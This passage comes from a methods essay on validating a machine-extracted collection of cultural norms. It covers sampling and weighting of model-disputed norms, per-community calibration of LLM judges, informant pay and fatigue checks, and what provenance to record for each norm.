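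Another option is to have several models judge each norm and show people the ones on which the models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports using this method to find contested items, because models disagreed with each other much more about texts that also divided human annotators. A norm that models disagree about may therefore be ambiguous or hold in only part of the community. But models often share mistakes, so this method will miss norms that they all misread in the same way.

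Suppose three models disagree about 2,000 of the 20,000 norms, and half of those 2,000 are wrong. Reviewing all the disputed norms would find 1,000 errors, while reviewing 2,000 norms chosen at random from the full set would find only about 440. But the 18,000 undisputed norms would still contain 3,400 errors. A builder who reviewed only the disputed norms would not know this, because no informant would have seen the others.

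It is therefore better to divide the checks between disputed norms and a random sample of the rest. If informants check 300 disputed norms and 100 chosen at random from the other 18,000, they should find about 169 errors, nearly twice as many as in a purely random sample of 400. However, the estimate for the whole collection is less precise, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points instead of four.

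The builder also has to weight the answers. About 42% of the norms in this divided sample would be wrong, compared with 22% of the collection, because disputed norms make up a larger share of the sample. Each disputed norm that informants check represents fewer than seven others like it, while each undisputed one represents 180. With these weights, the estimate averages 22%.

Some norms deserve review regardless of the models' verdicts. One mistaken sentence about when parents hit children could do more harm than many mistakes about table manners. A builder could send all norms about violence, medicine or religious restrictions to informants, if the community permits it, and use the other methods for the rest.

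### Calibrating the model for each community

An average for the whole collection can hide poor results in one community. Suppose ten communities have 2,000 norms each. If 83% of the norms are sound in each of nine communities but only 33% in the tenth, the overall figure is still 78%. A stratified sample, which draws a set number of norms from each community, would reveal the problem. Even 40 norms from the tenth community would show that it was far below the average, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

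Ochieng and colleagues recommend checking model judges against members of each community before relying on the judges. Their results for the diabetes stories show how much the benefit could vary. The values in the last column come from applying Arawjo's formula to the correlations they found, assuming that the model labels far more stories than people do.

| Community | Squared correlation with model judges | Informant-only checks that one check would be worth |
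|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.67 to 0.79 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Hausa | 0.45 to 0.64 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Kikuyu | 0.25 to 0.41 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Xichangana | 0.15 to 0.26 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.07 to 0.16 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

These figures are approximate, since each correlation comes from about 40 stories. Still, they suggest that a model could save most of the interviewing for Luo stories and almost none for AmaXhosa stories. Subtracting about 40 points from the judges' Xichangana scores would correct their average but wouldn't help distinguish good stories from bad ones.

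A builder could calibrate a judge in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of norms from each community and have its members judge them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per group and refuses to calculate corrected statistics below 15.
2. Measure both the correlation and the average difference between the model's scores and the members' scores.
3. Use the model's labels only for communities where they track the members' judgments, and rely on people for the rest.
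4. Repeat the check with new norms after changing the model, the prompt, the language or the subject.

Thirty norms are enough to start using the method but not to measure accuracy well. If 78% are sound, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points without any help from the model. Reducing it to four points would take about 400 norms per community. If ten informants each spend a minute and a half on every norm, the work takes 100 hours and costs $1,500 at $15 an hour. Ten communities would cost $15,000, a fifth of the price of the quickest full review.

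Kim's calculations suggest that people should review more norms where the model is less reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 items, the most efficient plan used 33 human reviews in the group that the model predicted well and 61 in the other. But the largest saving Kim reports over reviewing both groups at the same rate is only 12.9%. The better reason to sample each community separately is that each gets its own estimate.

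Communities where models perform worst may also have the fewest available reviewers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little digital text. It found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and often relied on a single model. If a builder can't find enough community members to calibrate a judge, publishing fewer norms for that community is safer than including norms that only a model has approved.

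### Pay and fatigue

Small samples make it easier to pay people properly, but a careless informant distorts the results more because each answer counts for more. For *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025), four Japanese crowd workers each made 168 judgments for 6,000 yen. The researchers expected each judgment to take 30 to 60 seconds and the job to take up to two hours, which works out to 3,000 yen an hour. But 168 judgments at 60 seconds each take 2.8 hours, which lowers the rate to about 2,140 yen an hour.

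A fixed payment therefore penalises informants who stop to think about exceptions, which is what a builder wants them to do. Paying for recorded time avoids this. The paid time should include training, which can take a long time. In the African study, each representative spent about eight hours in meetings and focus groups, and also judged 20 practice stories and 40 real ones. Ochieng and colleagues gave them an internet allowance and gift vouchers.

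Deciding what rate is fair across countries is harder. Paying local rates makes the budget go further and avoids offering so much that people feel unable to refuse, but it can also mean that a Chinese informant earns far less than a Japanese one for the same work. A builder who uses local rates should at least publish them, listing what informants received separately from what the firm charged.

Tired people may start approving whatever they see. The Japanese study included dummy questions with implausible statements, which can catch people who always say yes. A builder could put a few false norms near the end of each session and repeat some early norms there to see whether the answers change. Showing each person the norms in a different order keeps the same ones from always coming last. In the worked case, 40 informants could each judge 100 norms in about two and a half hours, split over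 several days, and every norm would still get ten answers.

### What to record about each norm

Users of the collection need to know whether people confirmed a norm or only a model did. The invented records below show the difference.

| Field | Norm that informants reviewed | Norm that only a model reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Hosts should offer food again after a guest declines | Guests should take off their shoes at the door |
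| Source | Television comedy, five lines; model version and prompt on file | Forum post from 2024; model version and prompt on file |
| Scope | Friends and relatives visiting homes in two neighbourhoods of Pune | "India", as the model wrote it; untested |
| Who confirmed it | Ten residents, aged 22 to 71, from six households | Nobody; self-check score 0.91 |
| How they were asked | Open question first, then four versions of the norm | No interview |
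| Dissent | Two said that one refusal is enough | Unknown |
| How the norm was chosen | Random sample | Not in the sample |
| Date | Extracted in January 2026, interviews in March 2026 | Extracted in January 2026 |

The builder should keep the original machine sentence beside the corrected one, so that later researchers can see what informants changed. The reasons for the edits are worth keeping too, and *VideoNorms* gave its annotators a box for explaining them. The builder should also record the model and prompt behind each norm. If informants discover that one version of a prompt keeps turning jokes into rules, the builder can then find every norm that came from it.

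A public record should not name the informants. In a small community, even an age and an occupation may identify someone, so the builder may have to describe the group more vaguely and keep the details private.

Arawjo's checklist for studies that combine human and model judges covers most of what the collection as a whole should report, including how the researchers recruited people and chose the items, and how well people agreed with each other and with the model. For a norm that nobody has reviewed, the record should also show the estimated accuracy for its community. "Unreviewed; informants accepted 33% of a random sample from this community" is a much more useful warning than a self-check score of 0.91.
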